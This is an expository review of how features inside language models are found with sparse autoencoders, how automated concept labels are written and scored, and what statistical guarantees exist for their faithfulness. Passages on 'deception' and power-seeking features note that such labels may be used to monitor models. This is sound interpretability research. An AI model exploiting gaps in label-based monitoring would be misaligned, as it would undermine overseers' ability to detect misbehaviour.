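# Robustness and Faithfulness of Concept Labels in Neural Network Interpretability

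## How features inside a network are found and named

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes internally. Most of this work now concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. Researchers search a network's internal state for parts that correspond to concepts and give those parts short names, called concept labels, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "errors in code" or "deception". There are millions of these parts, too many for people to examine one at a time, so other language models usually write the labels. Researchers then use the labels to explain a model's answers, alter its behaviour and look for signs of danger. Whether they should use the labels this way depends on how well each label matches the part it names, and on whether it still matches after small changes to the input.

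### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token and revises that list layer by layer. These numbers are its activations. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision at layer l as

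h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

where a_l comes from the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and f_l comes from the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Each layer adds to what is already there, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

The obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron, one unit of the network's feed-forward part. Some neurons respond to only one concept, but this seems to be rare in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. No sensible label covers all four, and such a neuron is called polysemantic.

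Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation based on two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and a neuron is only one direction among many. If several concepts are present at strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction for one concept. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, in which one active concept looks like faint activity in its neighbours. A network can tolerate this interference if concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few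 of them occur in any one piece of text.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring points of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each of its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far this applies to real networks. They also considered three definitions of a "feature" without settling on one, which makes it harder to name features correctly.

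### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, someone has to recover a large number of overlapping directions from the activations alone. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first one, which stays fixed. It works in two steps:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder compares the activation h with many learned templates, the rows of W_enc, and gives each a score. It then shifts the scores by b_enc and applies the function φ, which sets most of them to zero. The result is z, a long list of strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength by its own learned direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h.

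Researchers usually call each item in this dictionary a feature. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer the word "latent", to distinguish the learned directions from the concepts that the language model may really represent. A feature's encoder row determines when it is active, and its decoder column determines what it contributes. Training links the two only loosely, so a description that fits one may not fit the other.

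Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. Rai and colleagues point out that without the second term, the SAE could memorise its input, since z has more entries than h. Explained variance is the usual measure of reconstruction. It is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. Neither term measures whether the features are meaningful. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a fundamental premise of the method is that good reconstruction from few features will yield directions that match the model's own.

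The early SAEs used the ReLU function for φ, which keeps positive scores and zeroes negative ones, and the L1 penalty for S, which is the sum of all strengths. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe problems with both choices in *Jumping Ahead*. Interference often gives an absent concept a small positive score, which ReLU keeps as a false positive. Lowering the bias removes the false positives but also lowers every genuine strength. The L1 penalty shrinks strengths too. If a feature's true strength is 2, the loss (2 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2, which is below 2 for any positive λ.

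Two replacements have become common. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the others, with no penalty term. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ, leaves scores above θ unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Their penalty is L0, a count of the active features, which doesn't shrink their scores. Because a count changes in jumps, it has no slope for training to follow when adjusting θ, so they estimate one from scores in a narrow window around the threshold. In their tests on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's openly released language models, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK for the same number of active features. Randomly chosen features of the two kinds were about equally interpretable.

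A toy example shows the differences. Each activation has three numbers, and the dictionary has four features: "cats" with direction (1, 0, 0), "courts" with (0, 1, 0), "recipes" with (0, 0, 1) and "ships" with (0, 0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. A sentence about a ship's cat produces the activation h = (2.0, 0.3, −0.5). The scores are 2.0 for "cats", 0.3 for "courts", −0.5 for "recipes" and 0.58 for "ships".

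| Rule | Active features | Reconstruction ĥ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | cats 2.0, courts 0.3, ships 0.58 | (2.0, 0.65, −0.46) | 0.122 |
| TopK with k = 2 | cats 2.0, ships 0.58 | (2.0, 0.35, −0.46) | 0.004 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | cats 2.0, ships 0.58 | (2.0, 0.35, −0.46) | 0.004 |

ReLU does worse with more features, because "courts" and "ships" overlap and both account for the same part of the activation. A slight rewording of the sentence that moves the third number from −0.5 to −0.1 lowers the score for "ships" to 0.26. This weakens the feature under ReLU and switches it off under JumpReLU. Under TopK, "courts" replaces it with a score of 0.3, so the list of active labels would indicate a cat and a court of law.

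Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so the features and any labels given to them missed up to 35%. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced that share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Yet when they ran GPT-4 on the SAE's reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

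An SAE's size also affects which features there are to name. Templeton and colleagues found a single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the language model could list every borough when asked.

### How features get their labels

An SAE produces numbered features without names. The method for naming them predates the use of SAEs on large models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues applied it to neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They collected passages on which a neuron was strongly active and had GPT-4 write a short description. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and had it predict how active the neuron would be at each token of other passages. They scored the description by the correlation between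 the predicted and true activations.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and scored each label. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Part of the problem was that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which a short phrase cannot describe. SAE features are easier to name on average, as expected. Templeton and colleagues compared random samples of features and neurons and found that automatic labels predicted activations significantly better for the features.

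Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned the method into an open pipeline for SAEs:

1. Run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, show a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 of these passages, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and have it write a label.
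3. Give the label to a scoring model along with a mixture of passages, and have it pick out those on which the feature is active. The success rate is a detection score.

Writing labels for a million features this way would cost about $200. The label depends heavily on which 40 passages are chosen. Labels written from the strongest passages tend to be specific, but they miss much of what the feature does at lower strength. Random sampling gives broader coverage, but the label sometimes captures the strongest cases less well. Sampling evenly across all strengths can produce a label too vague to be useful. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to reveal a feature that tracks something over several pages, a limit that Paulo and colleagues acknowledge.

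Some features are harder to label because they have more to do with what comes next than with what has just appeared. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words connected with reputation, though no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) describes a feature that an older method had labelled "citation numbers". In every passage, the feature was most active on the token immediately before the digit 8, so "say 8" was a better label. Lin's revised method shows the labelling model the tokens that follow the most active ones, along with the output tokens that the feature makes more likely.

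Newer work tries to make the labels themselves more rigorous. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, object that free-form descriptions can be vague and inconsistent, and replace them with a small structured language that is as accurate as ordinary labels and more concise. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an AI agent propose rival labels and test them on prompts written for the purpose, and they report sharper explanations than from a single attempt. Both results suggest that labels written in one attempt could be much better.

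### Where people meet the labels

Training SAEs for a whole model is expensive, so most researchers use published ones. The best known are in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which Google DeepMind released in August 2024. It contains JumpReLU SAEs trained on every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and on some layers of the 27-billion one. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers five sizes of the newer Gemma 3, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that making it required storing about 110 petabytes of data.

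Neuronpedia is the public website where people look these features up, and it currently offers a search over more than 50 million of them. Each feature has a page, or dashboard, with its label at the top left. The page shows the passages that activate the feature most strongly and the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and has a box where users can test the feature on their own text. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a language model wrote many of these labels after seeing the top activations, and only some of the labels have a score.

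Automatic labels vary in quality. One feature of Gemma 2 9B on Neuronpedia has two, "references to different types of microscopes" and "microscope objective", which are similar but would lead to different predictions about a sentence on electron microscopes. Another Neuronpedia entry, for Gemma 3 27B, has no useful label, only the labelling model's unfinished working, including lists of tokens. Two pages out of millions can't establish an error rate, but they do show that a label can go online without anyone having read it.

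A linear probe, often discussed alongside SAEs, is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations from examples labeled for whether a chosen concept is present. The probe learns a direction w and an offset b, and computes the probability of the concept from w·h + b, where h is the activation vector. The researcher therefore chooses the concept before finding the direction, which is the reverse of the order with an SAE. Rai and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows only a correlation, because the model may not use the information that the probe finds in its activations.

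Steering means changing a feature's strength while the model runs and watching the output. In effect, it adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation. In the toy case, raising "ships" from 0.58 to 5 adds 4.42 times (0, 0.6, −0.8), which also moves the activation 2.65 units along "courts". In the best-known real example, Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

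### Reading a label off a dashboard

In everyday use, someone runs a text through the model, lists the most active features, reads their labels and reasons from them as if they were facts about the model. Steering often starts the same way. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from Google, explains that once every feature has a label, a user who wants more of a concept, such as "cats", can turn up the feature with that label. A label can easily be plausible (convincing to a reader) without being faithful to what the network does. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) adds that a label's wording depends heavily on the prompt and on which model generates it.

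A feature might be labeled "cooking recipes" because the passages that activate it most strongly all come from recipe websites. Yet it may be inactive on a letter that explains how to make a stew without quantities or numbered steps, and active on instructions for assembling a wardrobe if it responds to any series of commands. Increasing its activation may fill the model's output with numbered lists unrelated to food. Someone who looks only at the top passages will not notice these problems, because those passages are all recipes.

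Each of these failures has real counterparts. Gao and colleagues recall a neuron from the OpenAI study that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" scored well, although the neuron is inactive for most of those uses. They expect such errors to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. Templeton and colleagues showed that strong activity in their Golden Gate feature nearly always indicated the bridge, while weak activity also occurred for other landmarks. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present, so they did only a basic check using the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. They had also chosen their showcase features for being easy to interpret, so the good results are weak evidence about a feature chosen at random.

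A label can leave out a feature's effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might prepare a capital letter for the next word or keep count of sentences. The label "full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell from it which one is true. This gap is more serious with a label like "deception". Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent lies without telling any.

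## What it means for a label to be faithful, and what can be proved

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from work on single decisions, such as why a model rated a film review as negative. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people and then used to explain a classifier's decisions. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing in the training ties them to how the classifier reaches its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge might rely on one to understand why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

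Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

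Feature labels have an advantage here because they imply predictions. If a feature's label is "cooking recipes", anyone with access to the model can check whether the feature is active on recipes and inactive elsewhere. People can help by deciding which passages are recipes, since this requires them to judge the passages, not the explanation. Each label has to be checked separately. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tested concept explanations of medical images by masking the relevant regions, and found that their reliability depended strongly on the concept.

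No short label will pass every such check. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so there will always be a mismatch on some inputs. They therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input, instead of rejecting methods over single counterexamples.

### Two sides of a feature

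A feature sits partway through a network. The layers before it determine how strongly it responds to an input, and the layers after it determine what that response does to the output. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, write these as two separate functions:

x → f(x)

z → g(z, rest of the layer)

Here x is an input, f(x) is the feature's strength on it, z is a strength that a researcher may set by hand, and g stands for the later layers. Input-side faithfulness means that a label correctly describes f, that is, which inputs activate the feature. Output-side faithfulness means that it correctly describes how changing z affects the model's behaviour. Oikarinen and colleagues study only the input side but consider both equally important, and suggest that a feature may need a separate description for each.

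Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found features in Gemma 2 for which a label correctly describes either the inputs that activate the feature or its effect on the output, but not both. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that score highest when its decoder direction is projected directly onto the model's output vocabulary, a shortcut called the logit lens. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how far the model's predictions shift towards the list when they amplify the feature after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

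One feature's list consists of spellings of "primary". Its input score is 0.82, so "the word primary" is a fair description of what activates it. Its output score is only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the output broke down into repetitions of "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Another feature's list consists of forms of "hair". Its output score is 0.81, and a moderate increase produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Yet its input score is zero because none of its top activating tokens were on the list. The label "hair" is therefore accurate for steering the model, but it would mislead anyone using the feature to find mentions of hair.

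Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two sizes of Gemma 2, and few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and those in the last third high output scores, while features in between were low on both. However, the scores rely on lists of tokens, so they may be too low for features that represent ideas with no characteristic words. That could explain some of the low scores in the middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues looked for abstract concepts.

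Sometimes a feature's role is clear only from both the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance and pushes the output towards "war". It seems to promote war as a figure of speech, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who saw only the label "war" might think the feature indicates violent content.

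Researchers knew of the problem before they had large SAEs. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, distinguished the information a neuron encodes from the information the model uses. They tested 300 neuron labels from the OpenAI study that had scores of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the inputs that matched its label, and only 50% of the inputs that activated it matched the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

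To test the output side, they ran the model on one input while setting some neurons to the values they take on another. In their illustration, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", and neurons labelled "years" are set to the values they take when the year is 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The actual tests used tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals. Neurons chosen by their labels mostly had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. The labels therefore failed on both the input and output sides, but passing on one side wouldn't have shown that they'd pass on the other. *FADE* (2025) cautions that measures of the two often correlate without implying a causal link.

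### Robustness is a different question

Robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature's label to be faithful, though many researchers have treated it as a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this practice to an assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, an explanation that changes while the input and output stay much the same must be unfaithful.

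A feature can be perfectly robust and have the wrong label. If the "cooking recipes" feature responds to any series of commands, it may stay active however someone rewords them, but its label would still be wrong.

A feature can also change because the model processes the input differently. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, make this point about scores for how much each word contributed to a decision. A network can process two sentences quite differently even if they seem equivalent to a person, and a faithful explanation should then differ too. Researchers usually guard against this by checking that the model gives the same answer to both. Ju and colleagues consider that a weak check, because a model with two possible answers would give matching answers half the time even if it reasoned at random.

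A better check is to look at the model's internal state. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposed comparing the change in an explanation with the change in the model's behaviour as well as the change in the input. According to *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), this led to three measures, which divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the internal representation or the output. A similar ratio makes sense for SAEs, comparing how much a feature changes with how much the activation changes. The encoder is deterministic, so a feature can change only if the activation does.

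The toy dictionary from the previous section shows the difference. Its "ships" feature has a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, and the activation (2.0, 0.3, −0.405) gives it a score of 0.504. A slight rewording moves the last number to −0.395. This changes the activation by only about 0.5% of its length, but the score drops to 0.496 and the feature switches off. Because the model's state is practically the same, the fragility lies in the feature and in any use of its label to mean "the model is representing a ship". If the rewording had instead moved the last number to +0.3, hardly anything in the activation would point towards ships. A faithful feature would then have to switch off, and the fragility would lie in the model.

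Even then, the label could be wrong as a description of the text, which still mentions a ship. Whether that matters depends on whether someone is using the feature to search documents or to monitor the model. It is also hard to tell whether a model's state has stayed the same in the relevant respect. A small change in the whole activation can be a large change in one faint concept, and measuring that concept requires a tool other than the feature being tested, such as a linear probe. A bi-Lipschitz condition defines robustness more strictly, by setting upper and lower limits on how much the features may change for a given change in the input, but it doesn't involve the labels.

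### Labelling as the inverse of learning

Input-side faithfulness is easier to analyze mathematically because it compares two functions of the same input. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses this to prove what it describes as the first guarantees of their kind for labels. The paper is about neurons in image networks, but its definitions also cover SAE features and linear probes.

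A label can be treated as a function c(x) that gives the probability that the concept is present in input x. To define this function, a person or another model first has to interpret the label's wording. For example, Huang and colleagues found that over 30% of the OpenAI neuron labels contain the words "related to", and they ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food.

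A similarity function sim(f, c) then measures how well the label matches the feature. Yan and colleagues leave the choice of measure open. Three common ones are:

- Accuracy, the probability that the feature is active exactly when the concept is present.
- AUROC, the probability that the feature is stronger on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it.
- IoU (intersection over union), the share of inputs with both the concept and an active feature among all inputs with at least one of them.

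Nobody can compute these over every possible input, so researchers estimate them on a sample, the probing dataset D. Labelling a feature means choosing, from a list C of candidate concepts, the one with the highest estimated similarity:

ĉ = the c in C that maximises estimated sim(f, c) on D

Yan and colleagues observe that labelling is roughly machine learning in reverse. In ordinary training, people supply a concept, such as "cat", and an algorithm searches for a network that matches it. In labelling, the network already exists, and an algorithm searches for a concept that matches part of it. Both searches optimise a score on a limited sample, so either can select a match that scores well only by chance. Yan and colleagues use tools from learning theory to limit this risk in labelling.

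Let r(δ) be an error margin that the estimate for one fixed concept exceeds with probability at most δ. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept in C satisfies

|estimated sim − true sim| ≤ r(δ/|C|)

where |C| is the number of candidates. The proof is short. Each concept has at most a δ/|C| chance of exceeding this wider margin, and adding up |C| such chances gives at most δ. It requires a finite list of concepts and a probing dataset drawn independently from the inputs of interest.

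Corollary 3.2 concerns the winner. If c* is the best concept on the list, then with the same probability

sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r(δ/|C|)

The error term doubles because the winning concept's estimate may be too high by r while the best concept's estimate is too low by r.

### How large the error is

The margin depends on the similarity measure. This example uses 10,000 test inputs, 1,000 candidate concepts and δ = 0.05, which means 95% confidence. The margins all contain L = ln(2|C|/δ), where |C| is the number of candidate concepts, so here L = ln(40,000), or about 10.6. In the table, n is the number of inputs, ρ is the share of inputs with the concept, and m is the number of inputs where the concept is present, the feature is active, or both.

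| Measure | Error term r | Concept in 1 of 20 inputs | Concept in 1 of 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | √(L / 2n) | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| AUROC | √(L / 2ρ(1 − ρ)n) | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| IoU | √(L / 2m) | 0.09 (m = 700) | 0.10 (m = 501) or 0.73 (m = 10) |

For accuracy, the chosen label scores within 0.046 of the best one on the list. For AUROC and a concept that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, the doubled error is about 1.46. AUROC runs only from 0 to 1, so this bound guarantees nothing about the choice of label, and even the single error of 0.73 leaves almost every value possible. The errors are this large because 10,000 inputs contain only about ten examples of the concept. Reducing the AUROC error to 0.023 would take about 10 million inputs.

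IoU has two values for the rare concept because its error also depends on how often the feature is active. If the feature is active on 5% of inputs, IoU can be estimated from about 500 relevant inputs. If the feature is active only on the ten inputs with the concept, as a good SAE feature should be, the error is as large as for AUROC.

The number of candidates matters much less, since it enters through a logarithm. With a million concepts instead of 1,000, the accuracy margin grows only from 0.023 to 0.030. The corollary doesn't apply to automated labelling, where a language model can write almost any phrase, because the model doesn't search the whole list of concepts for the best score. But a researcher who tests one finished label on new, randomly chosen inputs needs no correction for the other candidates, and the accuracy margin falls to 0.014.

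All these figures are worst cases, and actual errors may be much smaller. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) compared actual errors in an image network with some other bounds, on how well a set of concepts can stand in for the network's activations. Every bound held, but one was about four to ten times the actual error, and another was 100 to 1,000 times as large as the actual error when the method used a nonlinear decoder.

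Yan and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true similarity between an artificial neuron and a concept. The neuron was active on 5% of inputs, and they drew 1,000 random datasets of each size to see how far the estimates strayed from the true values. For a concept present in 5% of inputs, accuracy converged fastest, followed by AUROC. For one present in 0.1%, AUROC became much worse than IoU. But the true IoU in that case is only about 0.018, so even a small absolute error may be large relative to it.

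In another simulation, they generated 1,000 candidate concepts, with frequencies from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and measured how much worse the chosen label was than the best one. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. Several measures they had no formula for, including correlation, followed the same pattern on synthetic data.

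### Why high accuracy can mean very little

Accuracy has the smallest margin in the table, but it is the least useful of the three measures for a rare concept. If a feature is active on one input in 1,000, a label that never applies has an accuracy of 0.999. A label for an unrelated concept that is equally rare and never present when the feature is active has an accuracy of 0.998. Under the corollary, the chosen label's accuracy can be up to 0.046 below that of the best label, so the chosen label could be either of these.

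Oikarinen and colleagues measured the problem by spoiling a perfect label in two ways. In one test, they randomly removed half of the inputs to which the label applied, making it too narrow. In another, they added random inputs until it applied to twice as many, making it too broad. For a concept present in 1 in 1,000 inputs, accuracy fell by 0.0005 for the narrow label and by 0.001 for the broad one, while IoU fell by about 0.5 for both. Accuracy changed so little because nearly all the inputs it counts as correct have neither the concept nor any activity. AUROC, in the form that Yan and colleagues use, fell by 0.25 for the broad label but by only 0.0003 for the narrow one.

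SAE features are rare by design, which makes their labels hard to evaluate. Accuracy is easy to estimate because it hardly depends on the label, but measures that do depend on the label need many examples of the concept. Random text contains few, so practical scoring methods add passages on which the feature is active. This changes the distribution, so any guarantee applies to the mixture rather than to ordinary text.

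### A set of labels instead of one

Yan and colleagues also ask whether the same method would pick the same label from a different sample of inputs. They test this with the bootstrap, drawing a new dataset of equal size from the probing dataset, with some inputs repeated and others left out, and labeling the neuron again. They do this 100 times and count how often the method picks each label. They then add labels to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The result might be three candidate labels with their frequencies instead of a single label.

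They applied this to two established labelling methods on three image networks. NetDissect compares the regions of an image where a neuron is active with the regions that people have marked as showing a concept. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table shows how often the most frequent label was chosen and, in brackets, the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs.

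| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% (3.11) | 51.2% (5.93) | 53.7% (5.61) |
| NetDissect | 79.2% (2.08) | 91.3% (1.34) | 27.8% (6.99) |

With CLIP-Dissect, between a third and a half of the runs returned something other than the neuron's usual label. NetDissect was very stable on one network and very unstable on another, so stability depends on more than the labelling method. Some of the disagreement may be between near-synonyms, which these figures count as different labels. A stable label can also be false, since a method that always returned "dog" would score 100%. In a test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the network has to process the images only once. Yan and colleagues haven't tried the procedure on language models or SAEs, whose public labels usually come from a single attempt.

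The set comes with a guarantee, under two assumptions. The correct label c* must be on the list of candidates, and its true similarity must exceed that of every other candidate by some margin Δ. Let p be the chance that a single run picks the wrong label, which they obtain by setting the error term r(p/|C|) equal to Δ/2. If K is the number of runs and k the number that chose a label in the set, Theorem 4.1 states that the set contains c* with at least the probability of having no more than K − k − 1 wrong runs out of K:

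P(c* in set) ≥ Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K − i), summed from i = 0 to K − k − 1

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from K. With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and accuracy as the measure, a lead of 0.05 gives p of about 0.007. For 100 runs, 95 of them in the set, the guaranteed probability is then about 0.999. With a lead of 0.04, p rises to 0.67 and the guarantee vanishes. For rare concepts the lead will be far smaller than either. If the best label is ahead by only 0.001 in accuracy, getting p down to 0.05 would take about 21 million inputs.

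The proof also has problems. Its final line swaps p and 1 − p relative to the theorem, which would weaken the guarantee as each run became more reliable. The version in the main text is presumably the intended one. More seriously, the calculation treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. If those images happen to favour a wrong label, most of the runs will too, and the set may exclude the right label even when the stated probability of coverage is high. The frequencies are good evidence of how much a label depends on particular inputs, but the coverage probability needs a better proof.

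### What the theorem leaves out

Yan and colleagues open with the example of a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. One of its neurons is labeled "lung opacity" but responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. Their theorem might not expose this mistake. If the probing images come from hospitals where the markings and the opacity nearly always occur together, "lung opacity" will have a high similarity, and the theorem will correctly guarantee this for images of that kind. The guarantee doesn't apply at a hospital with different markings, because the theorem assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs of interest. Oikarinen and colleagues mention a similar case in language, where neurons in the model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another.

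Another limit is that Corollary 3.2 compares the chosen label only with others on the list of candidates. If "hospital markings" isn't on the list, the best available label may be a poor one. Theorem 3.1 helps somewhat, because it also bounds the error in the similarity itself. If the best label had an IoU of 0.2 with a margin of error of 0.05, that would show that nothing on the list fits well, but not which concept is missing. Lengthening the list weakens the statistical guarantee only slightly, but someone has to think of the right concept, and many features may respond to patterns that have no short name.

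The theorem compares f(x) with c(x), both of which are fixed before the later layers run, so it doesn't cover the feature's effect on the model's output. If all the later layers were replaced, a feature labelled "deception" would keep the same guarantee, whether or not it influenced what the new model wrote.

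## Scoring labels against text

Most tests of a label compare its predictions about passages of text with the feature's recorded activations. A hit is a passage that fits the label and activates the feature. A miss activates the feature but doesn't fit the label, and many misses mean the label is too narrow. A false alarm fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, and many false alarms mean the label is too broad.

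### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the "cooking recipes" feature, which really responds to any series of commands, is active on 200 passages out of 100,000. The passages include 150 recipes, and the feature is active on 120 of them. The label then has 120 hits, 80 misses (such as instructions for assembling a wardrobe) and 30 false alarms (such as recipes in the form of chatty letters). It fits 60% of the passages that activate the feature, and 80% of the passages it fits activate the feature. The table compares it with a narrower and a broader label for the same feature.

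| Label | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Detection score | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cake recipes" | 20 | 180 | 0 | 0.55 | 100% |
| "cooking recipes" | 120 | 80 | 30 | 0.80 | 80% |
| "instructions of any kind" | 200 | 0 | 1,800 | 0.99 | 10% |

The detection column is based on a test by Paulo and colleagues, in which a scoring model picks out the activating passages from a mixture. The column assumes a perfect scorer and averages the scorer's success rates on activating and inactive passages. Misses lower the score a great deal, but false alarms hardly affect it, because even the broadest label fits only about two in 100 random inactive passages. That label scores 0.99, although nine in ten of the passages it fits are inactive.

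In a generation test, a language model writes new passages to fit the label, and researchers check whether they activate the feature. Every cake recipe activates it, so "cake recipes" gets a perfect score, and the test doesn't detect the label's 180 misses. Boggust and colleagues describe the same pattern in the real metrics, where slightly narrow labels do well on generation and slightly broad ones on detection, so a label needs to pass both tests.

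Fuzzing is detection at the level of single tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. If a feature is active on the word "the" only in legal contracts, the label "the word 'the'" would do well at fuzzing because it identifies the right tokens. It would do badly at detection because nearly every passage contains "the". The label "legal contracts" would do well at detection but badly at fuzzing, since it doesn't specify which tokens in a contract activate the feature.

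Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings of 81 labels on 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed most closely with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for the older simulation method and 0.59 for detection. The two new tests are also cheaper, as scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing, but at least $3,600 for simulation.

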